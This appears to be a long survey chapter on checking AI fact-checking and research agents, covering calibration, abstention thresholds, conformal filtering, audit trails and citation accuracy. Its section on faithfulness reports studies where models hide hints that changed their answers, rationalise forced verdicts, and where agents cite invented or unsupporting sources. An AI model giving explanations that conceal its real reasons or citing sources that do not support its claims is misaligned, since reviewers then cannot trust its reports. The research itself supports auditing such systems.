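A verifier can recognise an error without being able to correct it. DeepVerifier caught 30 of 42 wrong answers in one test, but ten rounds of its feedback produced a net gain of only about ten correct answers on GAIA's web tasks. A warning can still help someone who would otherwise have relied on the wrong answer. If a system reports that it found no independent source for Harwick's 30% cut, a reader can contact the regulator, even though the system hasn't found the right figure.

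Verification can also leave a record that people can inspect. GauntletScore was not measurably more accurate than its strongest reader alone, but it stored the findings behind each verdict. Voting on final answers records how many attempts agreed but gives no single argument for the result.

The record is useful only if its reasoning is sound, and a correct answer doesn't guarantee that. Gupta and colleagues gave outside language models the chains of steps that had passed verification, but not the correct answers. The models accepted 61% to 68% of the chains, although 87.6% of the final answers were right. In 25 of 105 cases, the answer was correct but an outside model rejected the argument. Some of these rejections may be mistakes, because the models saw a shortened version of each chain and no person checked their judgments.

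A refusal to answer can be just as hard to interpret. In a separate trial of the same system on 100 problems, 88 runs finished without a technical error. In 52 of those, the system failed to format the solution as required, so no judge examined it. If the log recorded only "declined", those formatting failures would look like doubts about the answer.

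## How confident should the system be, and when should it decline to answer?

A system can decide consistently when to give a verdict and when to abstain only if it has reliable probabilities and a rule for how probable a claim must be before the system asserts it.

### Calibration and the Brier score

A system is calibrated if its probabilities match how often its claims are true. Among the claims it rates at 80%, about 80% should be true. Researchers test calibration on many claims with known answers, because a single verdict can't show it.

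The usual measure is expected calibration error. Researchers group verdicts with similar probabilities, find the gap in each group between the average probability and the share of verdicts that were right, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. A score of zero is perfect, and *NOVA* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work that treats anything above 0.25 as unsatisfactory.

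The Brier score is the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where a true claim counts as 1 and a false one as 0. A lower score is better. If a system gives the 30% claim about Harwick a probability of 0.25, the squared difference is 0.06 (0.25²) if the claim is false and 0.56 (0.75²) if it is true. Answering 50% every time gives a score of 0.25.

Suppose three systems judge the same ten claims, six of which are true.

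| System | Probabilities | Calibration error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 for all ten | 0 | 0.24 |
| B | 0.8 for five claims (four are true), 0.4 for the other five (two are true) | 0 | 0.20 |
| C | 0.99 for the first five, 0.01 for the other five | 0.29 | 0.29 |

System A is perfectly calibrated but doesn't distinguish true claims from false ones. B is equally well calibrated and partly separates them, so its Brier score is lower (better). C sorts the claims exactly as B does, so both would be right seven times out of ten if they had to answer "true" or "false". But C is so overconfident that its Brier score is worse than that of a system that always answers 50%.

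### Four ways to get a probability

The simplest way to get a probability is to ask the model to state one. A second is to read the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words, such as "True" and "False". A third is to ask the same question several times and measure how well the answers agree. A fourth is to calculate a probability from the evidence, as with the likelihood ratios for Harwick.

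*Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (Wang, Khalid and colleagues, 2026) compared versions of the first three. Five models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, judged claims from three fact-checking datasets without looking anything up. To measure agreement, the researchers had each model explain why a claim was true and then why it was false, and a second model measured how much the explanations contradicted each other. For the claim "The capital of Australia is Sydney", a model that has learned the correct capital will mention Canberra in both explanations.

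Across the 15 combinations of model and dataset, calibration error averaged 0.34 for stated confidence, 0.32 for word probabilities and 0.23 for agreement between explanations. Wang and colleagues recommend combining word probabilities with agreement, but the combination also averaged 0.23, and agreement alone did better in nine of the 15 cases. The models are now old, and even the lowest average error is only just below the 0.25 mark.

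Word probabilities also depend on how researchers measure them. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, kept the answers of five small open models fixed and changed only the text before each answer. The average probability of the answer's words was 0.15 after a bare question and 0.73 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer.

Changing the prompt also affected which answers looked most reliable. With the bare question, a correct answer had a higher probability than a wrong one 57% of the time, barely better than chance. With the original prompt, this rose to 76%. Stated confidence was higher for the correct answer 70% of the time, so which method looked better depended on the prompt.

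Training can make a model's stated confidence much more accurate. In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026), asking a model to evaluate its own answers lowered its calibration error only from 0.357 to 0.340, while training it to state its confidence lowered the error to 0.036. The trained model still gave the exact correct answer only about 27% of the time, but its stated confidence was a much better guide to when it was likely to be wrong.

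Without such training, asking a model the same question several times helps to gauge its confidence. *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (2026) found that this was steadier than having the model state its confidence as a single number, with some exceptions. It also found that hedging words were hard to convert into reliable probabilities.

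Asking the same question in opposite forms can also expose a bias towards "yes". *LLM-based Corroborating and Refuting Evidence Retrieval for Scientific Claim Verification* (Wang, Foulds and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that asks, several times and in different words, whether a paper shows a claim to be true and whether it shows the claim to be false. Suppose the model answers "yes" to the first question nine times out of ten and "no" to the second six times out of ten. With equal weights, the confidence that the paper supports the claim is the average of 0.9 and 0.6, which is 0.75. A model that always answered "yes" would get 0.5.

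Another of their rules combines the two sets of answers as if they were separate evidence. At full weight, it gives the same answers a confidence of 0.93. The rule has the same flaw as counting three models' readings of the Harwick statement as three sources, because all the answers concern one paper.

### Confidence when sources conflict

A system should become less confident when it finds good evidence on both sides, but models often don't. Liu, Wang and colleagues gave two small open models a passage containing the right answer, then added two passages supporting a wrong one. The models' stated confidence stayed about the same, while their calibration got much worse. Adding irrelevant passages made them more confident.

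The researchers then trained models on about 2,000 examples to ignore irrelevant passages and, when passages conflict, to rely on what they had learned in earlier training. Calibration improved, but the rule for conflicts would work poorly for Harwick. A model that had learned nothing about the plant's 2025 emissions would have nothing to rely on, and it would be ignoring the regulator's figures.

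Judging each source separately, as Biswas and Uzuner did, seems to work better, because confidence then usually falls when the sources disagree. *EvidentialRAG* (2026) also calculates a total amount of evidence from all the sources. Its calibration error was 0.122, compared with 0.245 for ordinary retrieval and 0.154 for the best other method tested. About 73% of its refusals were appropriate, and it refused in 68% of the cases where it should have. The corresponding figures for ordinary retrieval were 15% and 8%.

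Decision models vary widely in how well they are calibrated. *Do We Need an LLM to Know Why Sources Conflict?* (Khatri, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 of them on 406 web searches. The models had to decide whether the results disagreed and, if so, why. Some pages might be out of date, for example, or the topic might be a matter of opinion. Calibration errors ranged from 0.03 to 0.19, and seven of the models were overconfident. Two models were both 61.8% accurate but had calibration errors of 0.03 and 0.10, so a developer can't judge calibration from accuracy.

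### How sure is sure enough?

The right threshold depends on the cost of each kind of mistake. Let p be the probability that a claim is true, A the cost of asserting a false claim, and R the cost of leaving out a true one. Asserting the claim has an expected cost of (1 − p)A, because it does harm only if the claim is false. Leaving it out has an expected cost of pR. Asserting is cheaper when

(1 − p)A < pR, which is the same as p > A/(A + R)

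If a wrong assertion is nine times as bad as a wrong omission, A is 9, R is 1 and the threshold is 0.9. A newspaper accusing a company of lying might want a higher threshold, while a researcher collecting leads might accept 0.5.

With a regulator that is right 90% of the time, the probability that Harwick cut its emissions by 30% was 0.25. Asserting the claim would have an expected loss of 6.75, compared with 0.25 for leaving it out. The system can't deny the claim either, because a denial also needs a probability of 0.9 and this one has 0.75. It couldn't deny the claim even with the more reliable regulator assumed earlier, because the claim's probability was then 0.13 and a denial requires it to be below 0.1.

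The system should therefore leave the 30% claim undecided, but it can still assert related claims that pass the threshold. It could report that the company announced a 30% cut, that the regulator's figures show 8%, and that the larger figure is probably wrong. If one more independent source that is right more than 75% of the time contradicted the claim, the claim's probability would fall from 0.25 to below 0.1, and the system could deny it outright.

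This rule works only if the probabilities are well calibrated. If claims rated at 0.9 are true only 70% of the time, asserting one has an expected loss of 2.7, compared with 0.7 for leaving it out. *TypedBench* (2026) found a similar problem when decision models assigned priorities to support tickets. When giving a ticket too low a priority was the worse mistake, acting on the probabilities from the two most accurate models led to greater losses than following their top answers. The same model could also be overconfident on one question and underconfident on another, so developers need to correct calibration separately for each question.

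Declining to answer doesn't necessarily reduce errors. Yang (2026), in *Calibrated Selective Fact-Checking via Evidence Chain Evaluation*, tested a fact-checker built on GPT-5.4 that could answer "uncertain". It gave a verdict on 89 of 95 claims and got 97.8% of those right. GPT-5.4 with ordinary web search and no option to abstain judged all 95 and got 97.9% right. Both systems made two errors, even though the first abstained on six claims.

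The abstaining system also had a worse Brier score, 0.039 compared with 0.021. Yang counted each "uncertain" as a probability of 0.5, and those six answers alone added 0.016. The claims were probably too easy to show what abstention can do, since GPT-5.4 got 96.8% right without searching.

### Conformal filtering

Conformal filtering chooses a threshold from past results instead of trusting the probabilities themselves. It deletes the lowest-scoring claims from an answer so that, in a chosen share of answers, no false claim remains. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) traces the method to work by Mohri and Hashimoto in 2024. For a 90% guarantee, it works as follows:

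1. Collect 99 answers to questions like those the system will face, split them into claims, and label each claim true or false.
2. Have a verifier score every claim.
3. For each answer, find the lowest cut-off that leaves no false claim above it.
4. Sort the 99 cut-offs from lowest to highest and take the 90th.
5. In each new answer, keep only the claims that score above that cut-off.

For example, an answer might contain three true claims scoring 0.95, 0.80 and 0.40, and one false claim scoring 0.60. The answer's lowest safe cut-off is 0.60, which removes the false claim and also the true one at 0.40.

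The new answer also has a lowest safe cut-off, but it is unknown. If the new answer comes from the same mix as the other 99, its cut-off is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined order. So there is a 90% chance that it is no higher than the 90th-lowest of the original cut-offs, in which case the filter removes every false claim. The verifier's scores don't have to be calibrated, but with a poor verifier the filter will delete more true claims.

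The guarantee is an average over answers. If a fifth of the questions were on rare topics, a system could meet it with 98% of its answers on common topics free of false claims, but only 58% of its answers on rare ones. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* (2026) describes a variant that adapts the filter to the question, though its guarantee is still an average. *IntroConformal* (2026), which checks descriptions of images, has a looser guarantee, which limits the average share of false claims left in an answer. At a 10% limit, an answer with ten claims could often contain a false one.

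The labels used in the first step also determine what the guarantee covers. If they record only whether a reference text supports each claim, the filter's guarantee covers only that support, not whether the claims are true.

*Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested the method on biographies, mathematics problems and search questions. At high guarantee levels, the filter often removed so much that the answer was useless or empty. An empty answer still counts as a success because it contains no false claims. With 99 past answers, a 99% guarantee requires the highest of their cut-offs, so one false claim with a high confidence score can set the cut-off for every future answer.

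The guarantee also failed when new answers differed from the past answers used to set the cut-off. When Chen and colleagues set the cut-off using claims written by GPT-4 and applied it to answers from the small model Qwen3-4B, the share of answers without false claims could fall below the target, especially in mathematics. Replacing some true claims with plausible false ones had a similar effect. Including enough such false claims in the answers used to set the cut-off restored the guarantee, but left many more answers empty.

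A small entailment model was about as good at scoring claims as a much larger language model and used less than a hundredth of the computing power, which is encouraging for developers with small budgets.

### Searching further only when uncertain

When a system is uncertain about a claim, it can search for more evidence instead of declining to answer. Vinod's scientific fact-checker, released in April 2026, searches when its verifier gives a probability between 0.25 and 0.80 that the supplied document supports a small claim. It searches approved sites, such as PubMed and the World Health Organization's, adds a summary of the results to the original passage and runs the verifier again. It stores the probabilities from before and after the search. A language model then combines the findings into a verdict.

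Only a minority of the small claims needed a search. On the 300 biomedical claims, removing the search step lowered the F1 score from 66.7 to 62.0, and replacing the final model with a majority vote lowered it to 52.1. GPT-5 Mini with ordinary web search scored 65.8, less than a point below the full system. The full system led by 1.2 points on a set of 1,000 medical claims and by about 3 points on a set of climate claims.

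The system has two weaknesses in cases like Harwick. If the supplied document is the company's statement, the verifier will rate the 30% claim as almost certainly supported, so the system doesn't search and never finds the regulator's figures. And if a search does find evidence that conflicts with the supplied document, the system answers "not enough information" without weighing the two sources. A safer rule would also trigger a search when all the support for a claim comes from one evidence root, especially one with an interest in the outcome.

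Wang, Khalid and colleagues try to catch confident mistakes with a system that answers from memory only if the model is confident and its explanations agree. If the model is confident but its explanations contradict each other, the system looks up the point on which they differ. With GPT-4o, the system's F1 score for detecting false claims on a difficult dataset was 0.76, compared with 0.66 for an earlier system that relied on stated confidence.

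Uncertain claims can also go to a stronger model. For each of 11 decision models, Khatri and colleagues sent the quarter of searches it was least confident about to Gemini 3.8 Flash, which was 70% accurate on its own. For eight of the models, the combination's accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from that of Gemini alone, at 25% to 37% of the cost. When Do Rosario and Atef passed uncertain claims to GPT-6 Astra, however, choosing claims at random worked just as well. Developers therefore need to test whether low confidence predicts errors on their own task.

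A confidence threshold also needs to be tested on realistic text, such as scanned documents and hurried social media posts, which contain many typos. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) found that a threshold set on clean text failed on text with natural errors, and that a single typo could change a decision that a model had given a probability of 0.9999.

### Forecasts as a test

A common problem with tests of confidence is that a model may have seen the answers in training. Forecasting avoids this because the model gives a probability before anyone knows the outcome, and the forecast can be checked once the outcome is known.

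Metaculus, a forecasting platform, runs regular contests between AI systems and its professional forecasters. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by an average of 0.26 points per question. If the teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 94% of the time. The professionals had led by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026.

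This is a statistical tie, but it doesn't prove that the teams are equally good. For the spring contest, which had 99 shared questions, Metaculus estimated that the average gap could plausibly be anywhere from 4.87 points in the professionals' favour to 2.37 points in the bots' favour. The result also applies to teams, whose forecast on a yes-or-no question is the median of their members' forecasts. Four of the ten professionals individually beat every bot in the summer contest. A team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12 points, so adding weaker forecasters made the bots' team worse.

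A second comparison supports the same conclusion but uses older human forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026) compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. The institute last collected their predictions in 2024 and estimates statistically how they would do on newer questions. Good Judgment, a company that employs superforecasters, objects in *Not So Fast* (2026) that the AI systems have kept improving while the human benchmark has stayed the same.

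Neither comparison shows that the bots are well calibrated. An overall score depends on both calibration and the ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones, so two teams can get the same score with different strengths. A direct test of calibration would check, for example, whether events that a team gave an 80% chance happened about 80% of the time.

Good calibration on forecasts may not carry over to fact-checking either. Many forecasting questions can be answered within months, but no later event will reveal exactly how much the Harwick plant emitted in 2025. A fact-checking system could make some of its verdicts testable by also predicting how the evidence will change, such as whether the company will correct its 30% figure within a year.

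## What must be recorded so that a conclusion can be audited?

Suppose a system gives the 30% claim about Harwick a probability of 0.25 and leaves it undecided. To check that number, a reader needs to know which pages the system found, what it took from each and how it combined them. Rasheed and colleagues call a research agent auditable only if independent reviewers can check its claims with far less effort than it took to produce them. An agent fails their test if reviewers have to repeat the research or piece together its reasoning from raw logs.

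### The record for Harwick

An outsider could retrace the verdict from a record like this:

| Item | Entry for Harwick |
|---|---|
| Exact claim | "The Harwick plant cut its emissions by 30% in 2025", and the draft sentence it came from |
| Searches | Both queries, one with the claim's wording and one naming the regulator, with the date and every result |
| Rejected sources | An article about the plant's canteen, which doesn't mention emissions |
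| Page copies | The company's statement, two newspaper articles and the regulator's table, each with its address and download time |
| Passages | The company's sentence giving 30% and the table row giving 8% |
| Judgments | The statement supports the claim, the table contradicts it, and both articles reprint the statement, each with the model version, prompt and output |
| Source weights | A ratio of 3 for the company and 1/9 for the regulator, with the reasons for choosing them |
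| Combining rule | Start at even odds, apply one ratio per evidence root, assert at 0.9 or above and deny at 0.1 or below |
| Result | Odds of 1/3, a probability of 0.25, undecided |

Rejected sources belong in the record because an auditor needs to see whether the system ignored something important. *Discovery Foundation Models* (2026) adds failed tool calls and missing data to what should be recorded. If the regulator's website had been offline during the search, the system would have reported 0.75, and an auditor could see why from the record of the failed download.

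The record must include copies of pages because pages change. If the company later corrects its figure from 30% to 22%, an auditor who follows the link won't find the original figure. *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim* (2026) recommends keeping each original passage with its conditions, so that an auditor can separate what the source established from what the system inferred. For Harwick, those conditions would include any footnote about which gases the regulator counted.

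A full log of an agent's actions still leaves the reviewer to work out which ones matter for a given conclusion, as Kim, Miao and Liu (2026) point out in *LEDGER*. Their tool copies the log unchanged, and a language model then groups the entries and links each claim to the actions, files and checks behind it. These links are the model's interpretation and may be wrong, so the reviewer can always open the original entries.

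### What an audit can establish

An auditor can't tell from the record alone whether it is complete, because a search that the system never logged leaves no trace in it. The auditor has to compare the record with something stored separately, such as the search provider's log. To make later changes detectable, the system can store a hash of each file elsewhere. A hash is a short code calculated from a file's contents, so an edited file will no longer match its stored hash. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Agent Traces to Trust*, reviewed 71 works related to recording what agents do and found that few reported any protection against tampering.

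Checking whether the passages support the claims is easier, because the auditor can read the saved copies. A program can check whether the system followed its combining rule by repeating the arithmetic. If the stored result for Harwick were 0.75, the system might have ignored the regulator or counted the two reprints as separate sources, since both mistakes give odds of 3. The stored steps would show which mistake it made.

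A record can pass all these checks even if its conclusion is wrong. *Artifact-centered Claim-aware Observability for Autonomous Scientific Agents* (2026) notes that a log can accurately record the use of a biased test. For example, if the regulator were right only half the time, the arithmetic would still be correct but the probability would be too low. An auditor needs new evidence to test the conclusion itself.

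### Removing one source at a time

As with LEAP's forecasts, an auditor can remove each source in turn and recalculate the probability.

| Evidence removed | Odds | Probability of the 30% claim |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1/3 | 0.25 |
| Regulator's figures | 3 | 0.75 |
| Company's statement and both reprints | 1/9 | 0.10 |
| One newspaper article | 1/3 | 0.25 |

To test how much the company's statement affected the conclusion, the auditor has to remove the whole evidence root at once, meaning both the company's own page and the reprints. If the auditor removed only the page, the reprints would still contain the statement, so the probability would stay at 0.25 and the statement would seem to have had no effect.

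The same problem arises when a language model reaches the verdict directly. *Cited but Unused* (2026) tested how well removing a passage reveals what led a model to make a claim. The method scored between 0.54 and 0.67 for six models, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A model can often give the same answer without the passage, from another source or from memory. *Jevidence* (2026) therefore has a separate category for cases where removing any one relevant passage barely changes the answer but removing all of them does change it.

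A model's answers can also vary between runs, so for each piece of information, *Did the Model Use That?* (2026) generates four answers without it and compares them with the original. The comparison shows only whether the answer depends on that information. Removing a source that confirms what the model would have said anyway does not change the answer.

Researchers can apply the test to a whole system. *MuninAI* (2026) tested a research assistant on 50 questions, first with the source papers in its collection and then without them. The test blocked the assistant's internet access so that it could not find the missing papers elsewhere. Without the papers, the assistant usually declined to answer, which suggests that its original answers came from the papers rather than the model's memory.

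### Grounded claims and true claims

A claim is grounded if the system's own record contains the evidence for it. This doesn't depend on whether the claim is true.

*AgenticFinBench* (2026) audits the claims that 18 agents, each a combination of a model and the software that runs it, made when answering 230 real financial questions. The auditor, a language model, first looks for support for each claim in the agent's trace, which is the log of what the agent retrieved and calculated. The agent's own reasoning doesn't count as support. The auditor then separately judges whether the claim is true, using outside sources if the trace doesn't settle the matter.

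| | Claim proves true | Claim proves false | Auditor can't tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trace supports the claim | Grounded | Grounded | Grounded |
| Trace doesn't support the claim | Verified but ungrounded | Hallucinated | Unverified |

Depending on the agent, between 43% and 91% of the ungrounded claims proved true, so calling every ungrounded claim a hallucination would have produced that proportion of false alarms. For example, GPT-6 Astra correctly explained that the cost of capital includes both lenders' interest and the return that investors demand, but it hadn't retrieved anything that supported this.

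A DeepSeek agent made the opposite mistake when it reported that inflation averaged about 3% from 1915 to 1970. It had found that figure in some reading notes, but the book they summarised gives about 2.5%. The claim was grounded in a source but false, like a report that repeats the Harwick company's 30%. Such errors can lower an agent's quality score but don't count as hallucinations, so the hallucination rate understates the total error rate.

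Accurate systems don't always document their claims well. Of GPT-6 Astra's claims, 0.03% were hallucinations, but another 14.8% were true but ungrounded. For DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, running in a program called Pi, the figures were 0.62% and 1.5%. In a comparison of three models in three programs, the choice of program accounted for 28.6% of the variation in true but ungrounded claims, and the choice of model for 8.8%. Developers who want auditable answers therefore need to choose the program as carefully as the model.

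An incomplete trace can also make an agent look worse than it is. The auditor found support for about 1% of Seed-2.1-pro's claims, but it had only a partial log of that agent's work. On samples of claims, the auditor agreed with financial experts about 92% of the time in both stages, roughly as often as the experts agreed with each other.

### Tracing a mistake through a chain of agents

Many research systems divide the work between agents that plan, search, take notes and write, so a mistake can enter at any stage. Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, trace these mistakes backwards. They start with a sentence in the final report that its citations don't support, and compare it with everything received by the agent that wrote it. If that agent didn't introduce the problem, they run the same test on the agent that supplied the information, and continue until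 they find a mistake or reach the original web page.

Suppose a report says that the regulator confirmed Harwick's 30% cut. If the researcher's notes attributed the figure to the company, the writer made the mistake. If the notes credited the regulator, the auditor next checks the researcher's work.

The method distinguishes four mistakes. An agent may write something its input doesn't support, rely on input that had no citation, leave out the citation, or include only some of the citations needed. The researchers checked the original sources using page copies from the log, which avoids problems with paywalls and pages that change.

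One study tested three open-source systems on 20 research tasks. In Nvidia's AI-Q, 84.7% of the errors in final reports came from the orchestrator, the agent that assembles the report, and 14.8% came from the researcher agent. About 31% of AI-Q's errors were unsupported statements, and the rest were citation mistakes. In MS-Agent, 52.6% of the errors came from the orchestrator and the rest from the agent that writes the chapters. In TrajectoryKit, all of the errors came from the orchestrator.

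In a separate sample, 71% of the sentences written by AI-Q's researcher agent contained mistakes, compared with 31% of the orchestrator's. Much of what the researcher writes never reaches the report. The tracing method also stops at the first mistake it finds, so when both agents make mistakes, it counts only the orchestrator's.

Hirsch and colleagues used these results to test two fixes separately. In one, they gave the orchestrator excerpts from web pages instead of the researcher's notes, and in the other, they told it not to use information without citations. Each fix raised the share of claims with adequate citations from 64.5% to about 70%, but with only 50 tasks, some of the gain could be due to chance. The method's diagnosis matched human judgment for 76% of 50 sentences, so it is better at finding a system's weak points than at identifying the cause of a single error.

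### Auditing legal answers

*GANDR* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that answers legal questions and audits its answers claim by claim. A model drafts an answer with citations, and a second call to the same model, the Critic, checks each claim against the passage it cites. The Critic doesn't see the reasoning behind the draft, which might influence its verdicts. For each claim, it records the citation, a verdict and a short reason.

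In one case, the draft stated that a contract didn't address ownership of intellectual property, and cited clause 9. The Critic marked the claim as unsupported because clause 9 concerns revenue sharing. The system still delivered the answer, with the warning in its record, because release depends on a separate check of the answer's structure.

GANDR reached the right conclusion, with every citation leading to a retrieved passage, on 70.8% of 185 questions, compared with 59.5% for the best alternative. Qian and colleagues don't attribute any of this improvement to the audit. When they required the Critic to approve nearly all of an answer's claims before release, the score fell to 48.1%. The Critic then sent back almost every answer for rewriting, which made the answers worse.

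The warnings still help a lawyer decide what to check first. Tested against the judgments of two legally trained annotators on 148 claims, the Critic was correct in 80% of its warnings and caught 88% of the poorly supported claims. It was much less reliable at identifying what kind of problem a claim had.

### Is the explanation the reason for the verdict?

Many systems store the verifier's written explanation of its verdict. The model may have reached the verdict in a different way and justified it afterwards, so an auditor could mistake the explanation for the actual reason.

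Researchers test whether a model's explanation is faithful by adding a hint to a question, such as a user's suggestion that one answer is correct. If the hint changes the model's answer, a faithful explanation should mention the hint. Chen et al. (2025) found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet did this 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) repeated the test with 12 open-weight models and found rates from 40% to 90%.

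Young used a keyword search and found that models acknowledged the hint in about 87.5% of their reasoning texts but only 28.6% of their final answers. Keyword searches are crude, but the gap is large enough that an audit trail should include the reasoning text whenever the provider makes it available.

Irrelevant information also affects models that act as judges. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, had five small models compare pairs of summaries labelled as the work of a language model or an older program. When the labels changed from false to correct, the judges changed 76% to 85% of their verdicts, although the summaries were the same. The rate fell to between 5% and 22% when the judges first had to write notes quoting evidence, then score the summaries using only those notes.

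Devasier (2026), in *Reasoning or Rationalization?*, tested fact-checking with LLaDA-8B, which refines all the words of its output together instead of writing them in order. The model settled on a verdict long before it finished the justification. When Devasier forced it to start from a wrong verdict, it defended that verdict in 56% of cases. But the justification also influenced the verdict. The model was right 57% of the time when given its own flawed justifications and 97% of the time when given good ones written by people. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) found that, on some tasks, researchers could read a model's final answer from its internal state before it wrote any reasoning.

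Storing intermediate judgments solves part of the problem. If a program calculates Harwick's 0.25 from stored labels and ratios, as GauntletScore does with its ledger, those entries determine the verdict, but they don't if a language model reads them and writes its own verdict. The record also can't show why the verifier decided that the regulator's table contradicts the claim, but a person can check that judgment by reading one row of the table.

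### When the model changes or disappears

An auditor needs the same model to repeat the verifier's judgments exactly, but commercial providers often retire models quickly. *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications* (2026) covers 8,931 cases in which a biomedical paper named a model used in the work. In 42% of them, the model was already retired by publication or was due to be retired within two years.

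Models can become unavailable within three months. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) describes a study that used 15 models in late May and early June. By mid-August, ten of them were unavailable. The researchers still had the raw outputs, but they couldn't tell why some calls had failed, because their records didn't distinguish a fault in the model from a timeout or a fault in their own software.

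A model can also change while its name stays the same. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) cites GPT-4o, which had three dated versions and a default that could switch between them. *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress* (2026) adds that the version and settings may depend on whether a user accesses the model through its developer, a cloud company or a reseller. The record must therefore include the dated version, the access route and the settings.

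Anyone with a copy of an open-weight model and enough computing power can keep running the same version. *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance* (2025) suggests comparing commercial models with open ones for this reason. If the original verifier is no longer available, an auditor can still recalculate Harwick's 0.25 from the stored judgments and have another model judge the same passages. A person should read the passages on which the models disagree, because a disagreement doesn't prove the first model wrong.

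### A common format for records

W3C PROV, a standard that the World Wide Web Consortium published in 2013, lets different programs describe the origin of information in the same way. It distinguishes entities (such as documents), activities (such as downloading a page) and agents (the people, organisations or programs responsible). It can also record that one entity derives from another, so a system could use it to show that both newspaper articles came from the Harwick company's statement.

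PROV has no built-in relation for a passage that supports or contradicts a claim. Wang and colleagues define such relations and keep them separate from those that record influence. For example, if a false note in an agent's memory led it to search for the wrong year, the note would have influenced the result without being evidence for it. None of the benchmarks they reviewed tested whether a record captures the whole chain from sources to conclusion.

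## Do the citations in AI research reports support what the reports say?

Most readers never see a system's full record, so they judge a report by its citations. A citation can fail in four ways. Suppose a report states that the Harwick plant cut its emissions by 30% in 2025 and links to a page.

| Failure | What the link leads to | How to detect it |
|---|---|---|
| The page doesn't exist | A regulator's report that nobody ever published | Open the link |
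| The page is off the subject | An article about the plant's canteen | Compare the topics |
| The page doesn't support the claim | The regulator's table, which gives 8% | Compare the claim with the text |
| The page supports the claim but is wrong | The company's statement | Look for independent evidence |

Most audits stop at whether the page supports the claim and don't ask whether the page is right.

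### Invented links and irrelevant pages

A dead link in a report may be one the model invented, or it may point to a real page that has since disappeared. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) looked up each dead link in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages, and counted it as invented if the archive had no copy. The links came from reports that Du, Xu and colleagues (2025) had collected for *DeepResearch Bench*, a set of 100 research tasks. Across ten models and agents, 5% to 18% of links were dead and 3% to 13% counted as invented. These rates are approximate, partly because the archive lacks some real pages.

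Of the links given by the two research agents, 10.7% were invented, compared with 4.8% for the eight models with ordinary web search. But nearly three-quarters of the agents' links came from Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research, which had the highest rate of all, at 13.3%. For OpenAI Deep Research the rate was 3.5%, lower than for six of the eight ordinary models, so lengthy research doesn't necessarily lead to a higher rate of invented links.

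Rao and colleagues also gave three models a small program, urlhealth, that checks whether a link works, and let them replace the links that failed. The share of dead links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The program couldn't classify another 10% to 20% of links, often because the site blocked it. When the researchers opened a sample of these in a browser, 11% were dead, so the true share of dead links after replacement is probably between 1% and 3%. A smaller model, GPT-5 nano, ran the check but kept proposing links that had already failed. The test didn't measure whether the replacement pages supported the claims.

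Models also invent references to books and papers, especially when they can't search. Mobini, Algaba and Ginis (2026), in *Higher Reasoning Effort Improves Reference Verifiability and Changes Reasoning Summaries in GPT-5.5*, asked GPT-5.5, without web access, for 20 references related to each of 1,000 papers. At low reasoning effort, 78.3% of the references had a firm match in bibliographic databases and 12.4% had no acceptable match. At high effort, 84.8% had a firm match and 6.8% had no acceptable match. Some of the unmatched references may be real works that the databases lack.

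Some invented references reach court filings and published papers. *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (2026) lists an audit that found them in 295 of 17,842 computational linguistics papers. *MuninAI* cites an estimate of about 146,000 invented references in the scientific literature of 2025.

Checking that a source exists doesn't show that it is relevant. *BizSage* (2026) examined the citations that InternAgent-1.5, a research agent, gave on business topics. Only five were invented, but about 40% of the valid ones came from unrelated fields.

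### Fourteen models and three checks

In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models as research agents on 130 questions. A program split each report into sentences, matched them with their citations, fetched the cited pages and checked whether each link worked. A language model then judged whether each page was on the same topic as the sentence citing it and whether it supported the sentence's facts.

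| Model | Links that worked | Relevant pages | Pages that supported the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 99% | 96% | 77% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 99% | 91% | 69% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98% | 92% | 59% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99% | 90% | 59% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 84% | 54% |
| Codex | 97% | 92% | 54% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 99% | 88% | 52% |
| Pixtral Large | 100% | 65% | 51% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94% | 81% | 49% |
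| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 94% | 48% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 95% | 83% | 45% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99% | 87% | 39% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 81% | 61% | 34% |
| OSS-120B | 84% | 69% | 24% |

For the 11 frontier models, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% of pages were relevant, but only 39% to 77% of citations supported the claim. A working link to a relevant page is therefore weak evidence that the page supports the claim. The other three models, Pixtral Large, Llama 4 Maverick and OSS-120B, produced a cited report for only 17% to 40% of questions.

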